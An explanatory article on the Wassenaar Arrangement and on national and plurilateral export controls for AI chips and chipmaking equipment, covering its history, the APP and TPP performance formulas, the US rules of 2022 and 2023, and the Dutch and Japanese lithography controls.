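# The Wassenaar Arrangement and multilateral export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment

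## How the Wassenaar Arrangement works and what its lists cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a forum in which 42 states agree on which conventional weapons and dual-use goods should require a government licence to export. Dual-use goods are civilian goods, software or technology that also have military uses, such as a precision milling machine, an encryption program or a very fast computer. The states record the agreed items in two control lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods. Each participating state then writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself who gets a licence. The arrangement is not based on a treaty and has no formal means of enforcing compliance.

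The participating states include the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies build most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment. They also include Russia. China does not take part, and neither does Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces most of the leading AI chips.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The arrangement replaced CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western governments coordinated their controls against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Like its successor, CoCom had no treaty or charter. By the end it had 17 members: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Turkey and twelve countries of Western Europe. A staff of about 30 ran it from an annex of the US embassy in Paris, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a reference page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington.

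Each CoCom member could veto changes to the common lists and individual sales. A government whose company wanted to ship a listed item to a communist country had to bring the case to Paris, where one objection was enough to block the sale. In practice, this gave Washington a say over what a German or Japanese firm could sell in Moscow.

The veto applied only to sales that a government submitted to the committee. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Toshiba, shipped computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied their numerical controllers. The most capable machines cut along nine axes, enough to give a submarine's propeller the fine curvature that makes it quieter. Toshiba Machine had described them to Japan's trade ministry as a simpler model that fell below the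 CoCom limits, so Japan never submitted the sale to the committee in Paris. An employee of a trading company that had worked on the deal wrote to CoCom in 1985, but the affair became public only in 1987. The US Congress imposed trade sanctions on both groups the following year. How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is still disputed, since its submarines had begun to grow quieter before the deliveries. Enforcement clearly failed, though, and Wassenaar still relies, as CoCom did, on each member's own officials to check what exporters tell them.

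According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), compiled by its secretariat, CoCom's 17 members met in The Hague on 16 November 1993, after the Cold War, and agreed to end CoCom and build a wider arrangement, provisionally called the "New Forum". CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Its members kept applying its lists nationally to avoid a gap in controls, and six countries that had cooperated with CoCom without belonging to it (Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland) joined the talks. Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia joined at a meeting on 11 and 12 September 1995 in Wassenaar, a town near The Hague. Russia's entry had been possible since April 1993, when, as NTI recounts, the American and Russian presidents agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world market in high technology.

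The first plenary, in April 1996, broke off without consensus. It resumed in July, and 33 founding states approved the Initial Elements, the arrangement's basic document. The new lists took effect on 1 November 1996. Mexico became the 41st participating state in 2012, and the December 2017 plenary agreed to admit India as the 42nd.

### From a proposal to national law

Participating states propose changes to the lists. The Experts Group, made up of technical specialists from national governments, works through the wording and numerical thresholds of each proposal, while a General Working Group deals with policy. Both groups send recommendations to the plenary, which normally meets in Vienna each December under a chair that rotates annually. Licensing and customs officers also meet separately once a year. A small secretariat in Vienna supports this work but does not make decisions.

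A change agreed at the plenary has no legal force until states adopt it in their own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, which carries the edition agreed in December 2025, warns exporters that changes may take effect on different dates in different states. One change to the computer entry moved at the usual pace. The United States proposed it in April 2005, the plenary adopted it that December, and the American rule took effect on 24 April 2006. In Britain, ministers implement changes by amending the schedules of the Export Control Order. The UK government's *NTE 2025/13* (2025), a notice to exporters, describes one batch of Wassenaar changes to the munitions schedule as "routine technical updates".

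Three provisions of the Initial Elements explain much of what happened to AI chips after 2018. One is that the participating states make all decisions by consensus, so any of them can block a change to the lists, as Russia has done with additions since 2022. NTI says that Wassenaar, unlike CoCom, has no veto over list revisions, but the text of the Initial Elements contradicts this. The veto that ended with CoCom was the one over another member's sales.

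Under the provision on national discretion, the decision to allow or deny a transfer is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", so two governments can apply the same entry to the same customer and reach opposite results without either breaking a rule. Russia and Ukraine went further in a footnote to the Initial Elements, declaring that they regard the dual-use list as a reference list that helps in selecting goods. The footnote also named France until 2009, when the plenary removed the name at France's request.

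The remaining provision states that the arrangement is "not directed against any state or group of states" and is not to impede genuine civil trade. Unlike CoCom, which had a named adversary, Wassenaar has the general aim of preventing "destabilising accumulations" of arms and related technology. A participating state that wants to keep a technology from one particular country must therefore base that restriction on its own national policy. The provision does not forbid this, but it does make proposing a list entry awkward if the entry's only evident purpose is to hold back China.

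Participating states cannot veto each other's exports, so they rely on telling each other what they have refused. A state notifies the others when it denies a licence for a listed item to a buyer outside the arrangement for reasons relevant to the arrangement's purposes. It reports refusals for ordinary items on the dual-use list in aggregate, twice a year. For items in the list's two inner tiers, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List, it must report each refusal individually, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. These individual notices typically include the item, quantity, intended recipient, stated use and reason for refusal.

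If the Netherlands refuses a sale of a Sensitive List item, the buyer may turn to a supplier in another participating state. Under the Initial Elements, the Dutch notice does not oblige that state to refuse as well. If it approves an essentially identical transaction within three years, which officials call undercutting, it must inform all the other participating states within 60 days. This duty to report causes some embarrassment and gives the Dutch government a chance to protest, but only after the licence has been issued. States exchange this information confidentially, so outsiders cannot count how often undercutting happens.

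### What Categories 3 and 4 contain

The dual-use list has nine categories, from special materials to aerospace. Each has the same five parts: A for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, meaning the know-how to develop or produce an item. An entry's number gives its category and part, so 3.B.1 covers production equipment for electronics and 4.E.1 covers technology for computers.

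Category 3, electronics, lists chips in part A and chipmaking equipment in part B, including tools for growing crystal layers on a wafer, implanting ions, and printing circuit patterns (lithography). The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) also covers, in part D, software for designing gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers use in their newest generations of chips. An entry in part E covers know-how for designing a processor core with a word length of 32 bits or more if the core can, for instance, deliver more than four 64-bit floating-point results per cycle, or more than eight 16-bit fixed-point multiply-accumulate results. These thresholds are low for a modern design. Category 3 sets no speed threshold for finished general-purpose processors, so exporting the know-how to design a chip may require a licence even if exporting the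 chip does not.

Category 4, which covers computers, is short, and its Parts B and C are empty. Part A begins with machines built for extreme conditions (below −45 °C, above 85 °C, or under heavy radiation), followed by digital computers above a performance limit. The next entry covers "systolic array computers", "neural computers" and "optical computers". Despite their names, the first two do not include the usual AI chip. A neural computer is defined as a device whose hardware can itself change the weights and the number of its interconnections on the basis of earlier data, whereas a graphics processor running a neural network stores the weights in memory as ordinary numbers and multiplies them. A systolic array computer must let the user control the flow of data at the level of single logic gates, which the usual AI chip does not. The performance limit is therefore the part of these controls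 relevant to most AI chips.

### From MTOPS to Adjusted Peak Performance

Controls on fast computers require a measure of speed, and the participating states have changed theirs once. For the first decade they used Composite Theoretical Performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An Intel 386, a desktop processor of the late 1980s, scored about 6. The limits had to rise as commercial computers got faster. The US licensing limit was 260 MTOPS until 1998, then 2,000, and rose further after that.

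In December 2002, the states relaxed the controls on digital computers to "a significant degree" and removed those on general-purpose microprocessors, after taking into account wide availability and the diversity of suppliers, according to the public statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Meeting, Vienna, December 11-12* (2002). The reasoning was sound enough for its time, since anybody could buy such a processor inside a personal computer, and a licence requirement would have burdened exporters without keeping the processors from anyone. From then on, the list covered assembled computers instead of the general-purpose processors inside them.

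MTOPS itself was dropped three years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, explained why in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do in bulk for sound and video, so it overstated their scientific computing power by as much as a factor of two. It also did not distinguish racks of off-the-shelf processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and mattered far more for weapons research. In a 2004 assessment, the Departments of Defense and Energy chose 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the high-precision kind that physical simulation needs, as the most meaningful measure.

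The result was Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). An exporter calculates it in three steps:

1. For each processor, take the peak number of 64-bit (or longer) floating-point additions and multiplications it performs per clock cycle. Shorter operations do not count.
2. Divide by the cycle time. This gives the processor's rate R, in operations per second.
3. Multiply each R by a weight W, which is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other, and add up the results.

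For a computer with n processors, APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ. APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of adjusted operations per second. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has a rate of zero, regardless of its speed on other calculations.

The first limit was 0.75 WT. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended it partly by arguing that Chinese clusters built from commodity parts already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers, so a tighter limit would have controlled what China could assemble for itself. Later editions raised the limit to 3, to 29 and, by December 2022, to 70 WT, more than ninety times the original. It was still 70 WT in the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), which reproduces the Wassenaar entry as it stood in British law on 16 December 2025.

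### Two NVIDIA boards under the formula

NVIDIA's H100 (2022), B200 and B300 (2025), released in that order, are data-centre chips that AI companies usually buy on boards of eight. *Comparing NVIDIA Tensor Core GPUs*, a table from the hardware reseller Exxact, lists the H100 at 34 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 67 with its Tensor Cores, the units dedicated to matrix multiplication. It lists the B200 at 37 teraflops and the B300 at 1.2. NVIDIA removed almost all of the B300's 64-bit capacity and increased its speed at 4-bit arithmetic, which AI models can use but most physical simulations cannot.

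| Eight-chip board | 64-bit teraflops per chip | Board total | APP at weight 0.3 | APP at weight 0.9 | Above 70 WT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, ordinary units | 34 | 272 | 81.6 | 244.8 | Yes |
| H100, Tensor Cores | 67 | 536 | 160.8 | 482.4 | Yes |
| B200 | 37 | 296 | 88.8 | 266.4 | Yes |
| B300 | 1.2 | 9.6 | 2.9 | 8.6 | No |

With either weight, the H100 board exceeds the limit and the B300 board is far below it, so the exporter does not have to settle whether such chips are vector processors. The definition of a vector processor requires registers of at least 64 elements, and NVIDIA's chips process data in groups of 32, so the 0.3 weight seems to fit better.

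Exxact lists eight-chip systems with the Blackwell B200 and B300 at the same 72,000 teraflops in 8-bit arithmetic, but at 296 and 10 teraflops respectively in 64-bit arithmetic. An AI developer would put the two systems in the same class, but the Wassenaar formula covers only the older B200 system. In 2005 the drafters removed short operations from the calculation as a distortion. AI now runs on those operations, and the United States counted them when it later wrote its own measure for AI chips, Total Processing Performance.

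For the H100, the result depends on treating eight chips as one computer. A single H100 stays under the limit even on the most unfavourable count, at 67 × 0.9 = 60.3 WT. The exporter must add processors together if they operate simultaneously and share memory, which the Wassenaar Arrangement defines as a processor being able to reach any memory location in the system through hardware alone. The eight-chip board fits that description well because NVIDIA joins the chips with NVLink, a direct connection through which each chip can read and write the others' memory. Processors joined by a local area network do not count together, so a data centre with thousands of H100 boards on an ordinary network has the APP of one board for the purposes of the list.

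The same rule could bring the B300 generation back under the controls. NVIDIA also sells a rack in which NVLink joins 72 chips of the GB300 variant. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood puts that variant at 1.3 teraflops per chip, which gives the rack 84 WT at the higher weight and 28 WT at the lower. Which weight applies, and so whether the rack is controlled, would depend on the meaning of "vector processor".

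The entry does not cover a chip sold by itself, because it has no line for processors as such. It applies to digital computers, electronic assemblies (boards and modules), and components specially designed for them. Assemblies are covered only if they stay within 70 WT individually and are designed to exceed it in combination. An H100 board exceeds 70 WT by itself, so a licensing officer would have to treat it as a computer in its own right, on the ground that it accepts, stores, processes and outputs data. That question would not arise for loose H100 chips with the same total computing power.

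### Software

Software has given the participating states more trouble than hardware, and they have tended to agree controls on it and later loosen them. In December 1998 they freed encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits but imposed a 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption software, which the earlier lists had exempted. They dropped that limit two years later, when strong encryption was already becoming part of ordinary web commerce. In December 2013 they added controls on hacking tools. These covered systems that generate, command or deliver "intrusion software" (roughly, code that evades a device's defences in order to extract data or alter how its programs run) and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. When the US government proposed a rule to implement these controls in May 2015, security researchers objected that they would need a licence to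 report a flaw to a foreign software maker or to share samples of malicious code during an attack. By March 2016, as NTI notes, the US government had acknowledged that the entry needed renegotiation. The participating states narrowed it in December 2017, and the list now exempts technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", as well as software limited to delivering updates that a system's owner has authorised.

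## 2018 to 2022: why new chip controls left the Wassenaar route

When the US Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, signed on 13 August 2018, it expected new technologies to end up on the multilateral lists. The act requires the government to keep looking for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing controls miss. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the Commerce Department places an American control on each technology and must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The State Department "shall propose" the technology to the relevant multilateral regime. If the regime has not listed it within three years of the proposal, the agency responsible may decide whether national security justifies keeping the US control without allies.

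Congress had a practical reason for wanting allies to adopt the same controls. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, summarized the act's statement of policy in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (*Prepared Remarks of Kevin Wolf*, 2023). By his summary, controls that only the United States applies usually fail in the end. Buyers turn to foreign suppliers, who can spend the extra income on overtaking their American competitors.

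### The route in practice

The December 2019 plenary showed that the Wassenaar route could work. It added six recently developed technologies to the dual-use list, two of them for making the most advanced chips. The American rule implementing the new controls, published in the *Federal Register* (2020), explains both chipmaking technologies.

One is software for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints chip patterns by reflecting light of 13.5 nm wavelength off a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. The light strikes the mask at an angle, so the raised parts of the pattern cast shadows, and stray light blurs the image. Computational lithography software models these effects and distorts the mask pattern in advance so that the wafer receives the intended pattern.

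The other entry covers the know-how for slicing, grinding and polishing 300 mm wafers until the surface varies by no more than 20 nm within any site of 26 by 8 mm. The participating states chose 20 nm as the minimum flatness needed to produce 5 nm chips, then the newest generation, at an acceptable yield. Russia joined the consensus on both entries, neither of which covers AI chips themselves.

A control on AI software fared worse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) introduced a licence requirement, for every destination except Canada, for certain programs that train a neural network to recognise objects in satellite images. It covered only programs that offered a graphical interface for marking examples of the object, brought those examples to a common scale, colour and rotation, trained the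 network on them, and then found the object in the imagery.

The agency used a temporary classification, which lasts one year and may be extended twice if the government has proposed the item to a multilateral regime. The United States made its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the arrangement did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited talks in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. The second extension ran to 6 January 2023. The bureau's table of temporary entries still lists that as the date the software drops to the lowest level of control and shows no later extension, so the control seems to have lapsed. It is not public whether a participating state objected to the proposal or the talks never reached it.

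### A listed machine and an unwelcome sale

Listing an item did not determine who could buy it, as a Dutch case had already shown. In 2018 SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine from ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes them. The dual-use list already covered these machines because its lithography entry includes equipment with a light source wavelength below 193 nm, so ASML needed a licence from the Dutch government.

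The US government therefore had to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. According to a 2020 Reuters report cited by the *South China Morning Post* (2026), the Dutch government had granted ASML a licence in 2018. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. They checked whether American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value, which would have brought it under US law, but the share was not that high. They then pressed the Dutch government, including when the prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House in July 2019. The Dutch government let the licence expire, and ASML did not ship the machine.

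The United States no longer had the veto it held under CoCom, so it stopped the sale by putting diplomatic pressure on one ally, outside any Wassenaar procedure.

### The evidence for a Russian veto

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 left two participating states at war, and either could block any Wassenaar decision. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes the failure to agree on several list additions to "a Russian veto". Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta wrote for SIPRI in June 2026 that several major proposals had failed since 2022, and that talks on additions are often lengthy even without a veto.

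The European Commission similarly writes that the regimes agreed few changes in 2024 "as a result of the behaviour of Russia", in the memorandum attached to its *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), which updates the EU's dual-use list. Nearly all EU members are Wassenaar participating states, so the Commission could ask governments that had taken part in the negotiations. The recitals, which give the regulation's formal reasons, do not name Russia and refer only to "further commitments" that the member states have accepted.

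The European Commission's earlier *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) states that Russia "is reported" to be hampering new controls and has reportedly blocked important ones on emerging technologies. For the second claim, it cites Wolf's testimony. Wolf told the senators that Russia "appears to be blocking" most allied proposals, which he inferred from how few changes the participating states agreed on in 2022. The White Paper is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because both documents rest on the same inference by a single well-informed observer.

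Russia also seems to use the consensus rule to keep new members out. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) quotes a Montenegrin government document that says Russia has been obstructing admissions "for some time". The Russian embassy did not answer a request for comment.

The arrangement keeps its deliberations confidential, so outsiders do not learn which state proposed an entry, which state objected or on what grounds. Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* found little public acknowledgement of the blockages by member governments in 2023. The public record also does not establish whether the United States had proposed a limit on AI chips before it acted alone in October 2022, though somebody probably proposed one at some point. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after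 Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports on a European Parliament research briefing that presents the EU's 2025 additions, including advanced computing chips, as a way around Russia's obstruction.

Russia did not block every new control after it invaded Ukraine. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) lists new controls on supersonic flight technology and on rim-driven motors for submarine propulsion, agreed nine months after the invasion. The states also updated the entry for high-performance computers. If Russia had been determined to block all changes to the lists, it would probably not have accepted the control on submarine motors.

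### Three other explanations

The timing is evidence against Russia's veto as the original reason new chip controls bypassed the arrangement. The United States released its chip rules on 7 October 2022, and the first plenary since 2019 did not take place until 30 November and 1 December, so Russia had not yet had a chance to veto them at a plenary after the invasion. American officials may well have expected a veto, perhaps because of the technical talks earlier that year. Still, Russia's conduct better explains why proposals failed from late 2022 onwards than why Washington stopped relying on the arrangement.

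The pandemic better explains the delays before that, and the geospatial software is the clearest example. But in 2021 the participating states still agreed several changes without a regular plenary, including the entry on software for designing gate-all-around transistors. By October 2022 the next plenary was less than two months away, so a government that mainly wanted a list entry could have waited for it.

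Another difficulty was that, under its founding text, the arrangement may not be directed against any state. Wolf reads the regimes' mandates as requiring reasons for a list entry that do not depend on the country or company buying the item, and as leaving no room for strategic competition. This would have ruled out an entry written against China, but not one for fast AI chips in general, with each government deciding for itself whom to refuse. The EUV entry worked this way. The problem for the United States was that the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea could still have approved the Chinese orders that Washington wanted to stop.

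Wassenaar members have disagreed about China since the arrangement began. William Reinsch, then the US under secretary of commerce for export administration, told a Senate hearing in April 2000 that for Wassenaar's most advanced industrial economies "China is an important market, not a threat", according to the *South China Morning Post*. He added that they had told Washington they would serve that market. More than two decades later, Wolf found that most allied officials were not convinced that export controls should serve wider strategic aims, and suspected the United States of protecting its own industry. This disagreement would have been an obstacle to new chip controls even if Russia had left in 1996, and it probably mattered more in 2022 than Russia's veto did.

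Most allied governments could control an unlisted item only if it was meant for weapons of mass destruction. Their ordinary licensing powers otherwise depended on the regimes' lists, so when Russia blocked an entry, even willing allies lacked the usual legal basis for controlling the item.

### The rules of October 2022

In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously sought to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. He called this a "sliding scale" approach and said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Wassenaar's computer limit, which has been raised repeatedly, is a sliding scale in this sense.

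The rules released three weeks later put the speech into effect through licence requirements covering AI chips and the computers that contain them, supercomputers in China, and equipment for making advanced chips. They also barred Americans from helping to develop or produce such chips in China, even when the work involved only foreign-made items that were not on any control list. The government's stated reasons were China's weapons programmes and its use of computing in human rights abuses. Wolf thinks the administration had decided that a Chinese ability to make these goods at home was itself a threat. He notes that this was far from earlier practice, because one government was restricting one country's access to largely commercial goods several stages up the supply chain from any weapon.

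The Bureau of Industry and Security did not use the 2018 act's provisions on emerging technologies for these rules. According to Wolf, the agency wanted to act quickly, and those provisions would have required public comment first. The duty to propose a technology to the multilateral regimes applies only to technologies identified under those provisions, so the agency could also control AI chips without having to propose the controls to Wassenaar.

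Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, had to reach 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA's A100, the leading AI chip of the preceding years, narrowly met both, at 4,992 and exactly 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA then built variants for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, with the same computing speed but slower links, which put them outside the rule.

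In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition on links. It issued the revision in two parts. One covered chips, and the other, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered the machines that make them. The part on chips also gave the speed measure its current name, Total Processing Performance (TPP).

### Computing TPP

TPP starts from the multiply-accumulate operation, in which a processor multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. AI models consist mostly of such operations. The formula is

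TPP = 2 × M × L

where M is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second and L is the length of the numbers in bits. The factor 2 follows the industry's habit of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so TPP equals the advertised speed in teraflops times the bit length. The exporter works this out for every bit length the chip supports and takes the highest result. Manufacturers often advertise a doubled speed that the chip reaches only when half the entries in a matrix are zeros it can skip. TPP uses the lower, "dense" figure.

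For the two NVIDIA chips in the earlier comparison, the results are as follows.

| Number length | H100, dense teraflops | H100, × bits | B300, dense teraflops | B300, × bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 4,288 | 1.2 | 77 |
| 16-bit | 989.5 | 15,832 | 2,250 | 36,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| 4-bit | not supported | – | 13,500 | 54,000 |

The H100 therefore has a TPP of 15,832 and the B300 one of 54,000, about three and eleven times the limit of 4,800. Wassenaar's Adjusted Peak Performance ranks them the other way round, with an eight-chip H100 board above its limit and a B300 board far below, because it counts only 64-bit arithmetic, at which the B300 is much slower (see the table). If TPP were calculated from 64-bit arithmetic alone, even the H100 would fall under the American limit, and the B300 would be far lower still. TPP also applies to a single chip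 rather than a whole computer, so nobody has to decide whether eight chips on a board form one computer.

Buyers could get around a per-chip limit by combining many smaller chips, so the 2023 rule added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density is at least 5.92, which means a die of about 270 square millimetres or less. The H100 has a die of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4.

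### How the rule covers a chip made in Taiwan

A control on exports from the United States would have missed the AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The US government covered them with a foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing requirements to goods made abroad with US technology or tools. Rules of this kind date from 1959. The government used one in 2020 to cut off chips made for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and wrote a version for advanced computing in October 2022.

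Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip, orders it from TSMC and wants the finished chips delivered to China.

1. The company calculates the chip's performance. If it falls below the thresholds, the advanced computing version of the rule does not apply. Suppose the chip has a TPP of 10,000.
2. Chip designers rely heavily on software from American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. If the company used it, the production files are themselves a direct product of American software, and the company needs a US licence to send them from China to TSMC.
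3. TSMC looks at how it will make the chip. The rule applies if the chip is a direct product of specified American technology or software, or if a major piece of equipment in the plant is. One such machine is enough, and TSMC's advanced plants contain many.
4. TSMC looks at the destination. Because the chips are bound for China, they fall under American jurisdiction, although they never enter the United States. Since the 2023 revision, delivery to a branch of the Shanghai company in a third country has the same effect.
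5. TSMC must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence, and the agency presumes that it will refuse.

Neither Taiwan's government nor the Wassenaar Arrangement has any part in these steps. TSMC has strong reasons to comply, since a violation could bring American penalties and cut off its access to the machines its plants depend on. The rule would lose its force over a foreign plant that could do without American equipment and software.

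In 2022 the United States did not write an equivalent rule for chipmaking machines built abroad. ASML could still sell China its immersion DUV machines, which print with 193 nm light through a layer of water and are the generation before EUV. Japanese toolmakers could also keep selling China equipment that their American competitors could no longer ship there. To close that gap, Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls.

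## 2023 onwards: the Netherlands, Japan and others write their own lists

The machines in a chip plant repeat a few operations hundreds of times. They deposit a film on the wafer, coat it with light-sensitive resist, use lithography to print a pattern in the resist, etch that pattern into the film, then clean and inspect the result. Companies from three countries build most of these machines, as Saif Khan, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson showed in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), a study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are strong in deposition, etching and inspection. In Japan, Tokyo Electron competes with them in deposition and etching and leads in machines that apply and develop the resist, while Nikon and Canon make lithography machines. In the Netherlands, ASML makes lithography machines and ASM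 International makes machines for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the October 2022 rules as an attempt to use four chokepoints at once: AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the components that Chinese toolmakers would need to build such machines. A chokepoint works only if buyers have no other supplier, which was roughly true of design software. But a Chinese plant that could not buy an etching machine from Lam could try to buy one from Tokyo Electron, and no American company makes lithography machines for advanced chips.

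### The understanding of January 2023

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington at the end of January 2023. The three governments did not publish its terms, so outsiders have to infer them from the rules that followed. In March the Dutch cabinet confirmed new restrictions on chipmaking machines, "after apparently responding to pressure from the US" (DutchNews.nl, 2023). The foreign trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told MPs the grounds were national and international security and did not mention China.

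The result was a set of plurilateral controls, which like-minded states adopt in parallel outside a consensus body. Japan acted first. On 23 July 2023 it added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list: eleven for deposition, four connected with lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Exporters can use simplified licences for 42 destinations, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but need individual licences for China. The Japanese government said it had no particular country in mind.

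The Dutch rule, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), took effect on 1 September 2023. It requires an export licence for the more advanced immersion DUV machines, three kinds of deposition equipment, the membranes that protect EUV masks from dust, and the machines that make those membranes. The explanatory note argues that chips made with this equipment can be crucial to advanced weapons, and that the Netherlands' exceptional position in the supply chain makes a licence requirement proportionate. The ministry expected 24 applications at the start and 20 a year after that.

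The numbering in the Dutch rule may reflect the unpublished understanding. The rule's deposition entries skip from 3B001.d.12 to 3B001.d.19, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) pointed out that the rule's item numbers do not appear in the EU regulation. The drafters probably took the numbers from a longer list, perhaps one that the three governments had worked on together.

### One machine under two formulas

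The Dutch government needed a rule of its own because the Wassenaar entry on lithography does not cover immersion machines. The entry has two alternative tests. One is the wavelength limit that covers EUV machines, and the other covers any machine that can print features of 45 nm or less. For the second test the exporter calculates a minimum resolvable feature size (MRF):

MRF = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

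Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. A wider cone resolves finer detail. The aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but a layer of water between lens and wafer raises the limit to about 1.44, and the best immersion machines reach 1.35. The K factor covers the rest of the process, such as the mask, the resist and the angle of the light, and a more skilful chipmaker achieves a lower value. The lowest value that optics allows for a single exposure is 0.25.

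The EU copies the Wassenaar entry into its own list, most recently read here in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), with a K factor of 0.35. The Dutch rule uses 0.25, as does the American rule of October 2023 on chipmaking machines. For a 193 nm machine with an aperture of 1.35, the results are:

- Wassenaar entry: 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 = 50.0 nm
- Dutch and American rules: 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nm

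The same machine is therefore too coarse for the Wassenaar entry but well inside the Dutch limit. At a K factor of 0.35, no water-immersion machine can meet the Wassenaar test, because a 193 nm machine would need an aperture of 1.50 to reach 45 nm, which is more than water allows. At a K factor of 0.25, the necessary aperture drops to 1.07, so every machine with an aperture of 1.35 meets the test, but machines that print through air still do not.

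On its own, the lower K factor would also have covered older immersion machines that chipmakers use for cheaper chips. The 2023 Dutch rule therefore covers only machines that also have an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. Overlay measures how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed. To make features finer than a single exposure allows, a chipmaker splits the pattern over several exposures, which must line up closely for the chip to work. In ASML's range, the rule covered the NXT:2000i and later models, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*.

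| Text | K factor | MRF at aperture 1.35 | Overlay condition | NXT:2000i | NXT:1980i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar entry | 0.35 | 50.0 nm | None | Not covered | Not covered |
| Dutch rule, September 2023 | 0.25 | 35.7 nm | Up to 1.50 nm | Covered | Not covered |
| Dutch rule, September 2024 | 0.25 | 35.7 nm | Up to 2.40 nm | Covered | Covered |
| EU list, November 2025 | 0.25 | 35.7 nm | Up to 1.50 nm | Covered | Not covered |

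### The Dutch extensions of 2024 and 2025

In the meantime, the United States brought the older NXT:1970i and 1980i immersion machines under its own controls. Its 25% threshold for American parts had kept it from blocking the EUV sale to SMIC under its own law. In October 2023 it reduced that threshold to zero for these machines when they were meant for making advanced chips. A single American part was now enough to require an American licence, unless the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list.

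In September 2024, the Dutch government extended its export controls to machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, through Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024). ASML then announced that it would apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences for the two models affected, as Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* reported. The extension tightened Dutch law and also returned decisions on these exports to the Dutch government.

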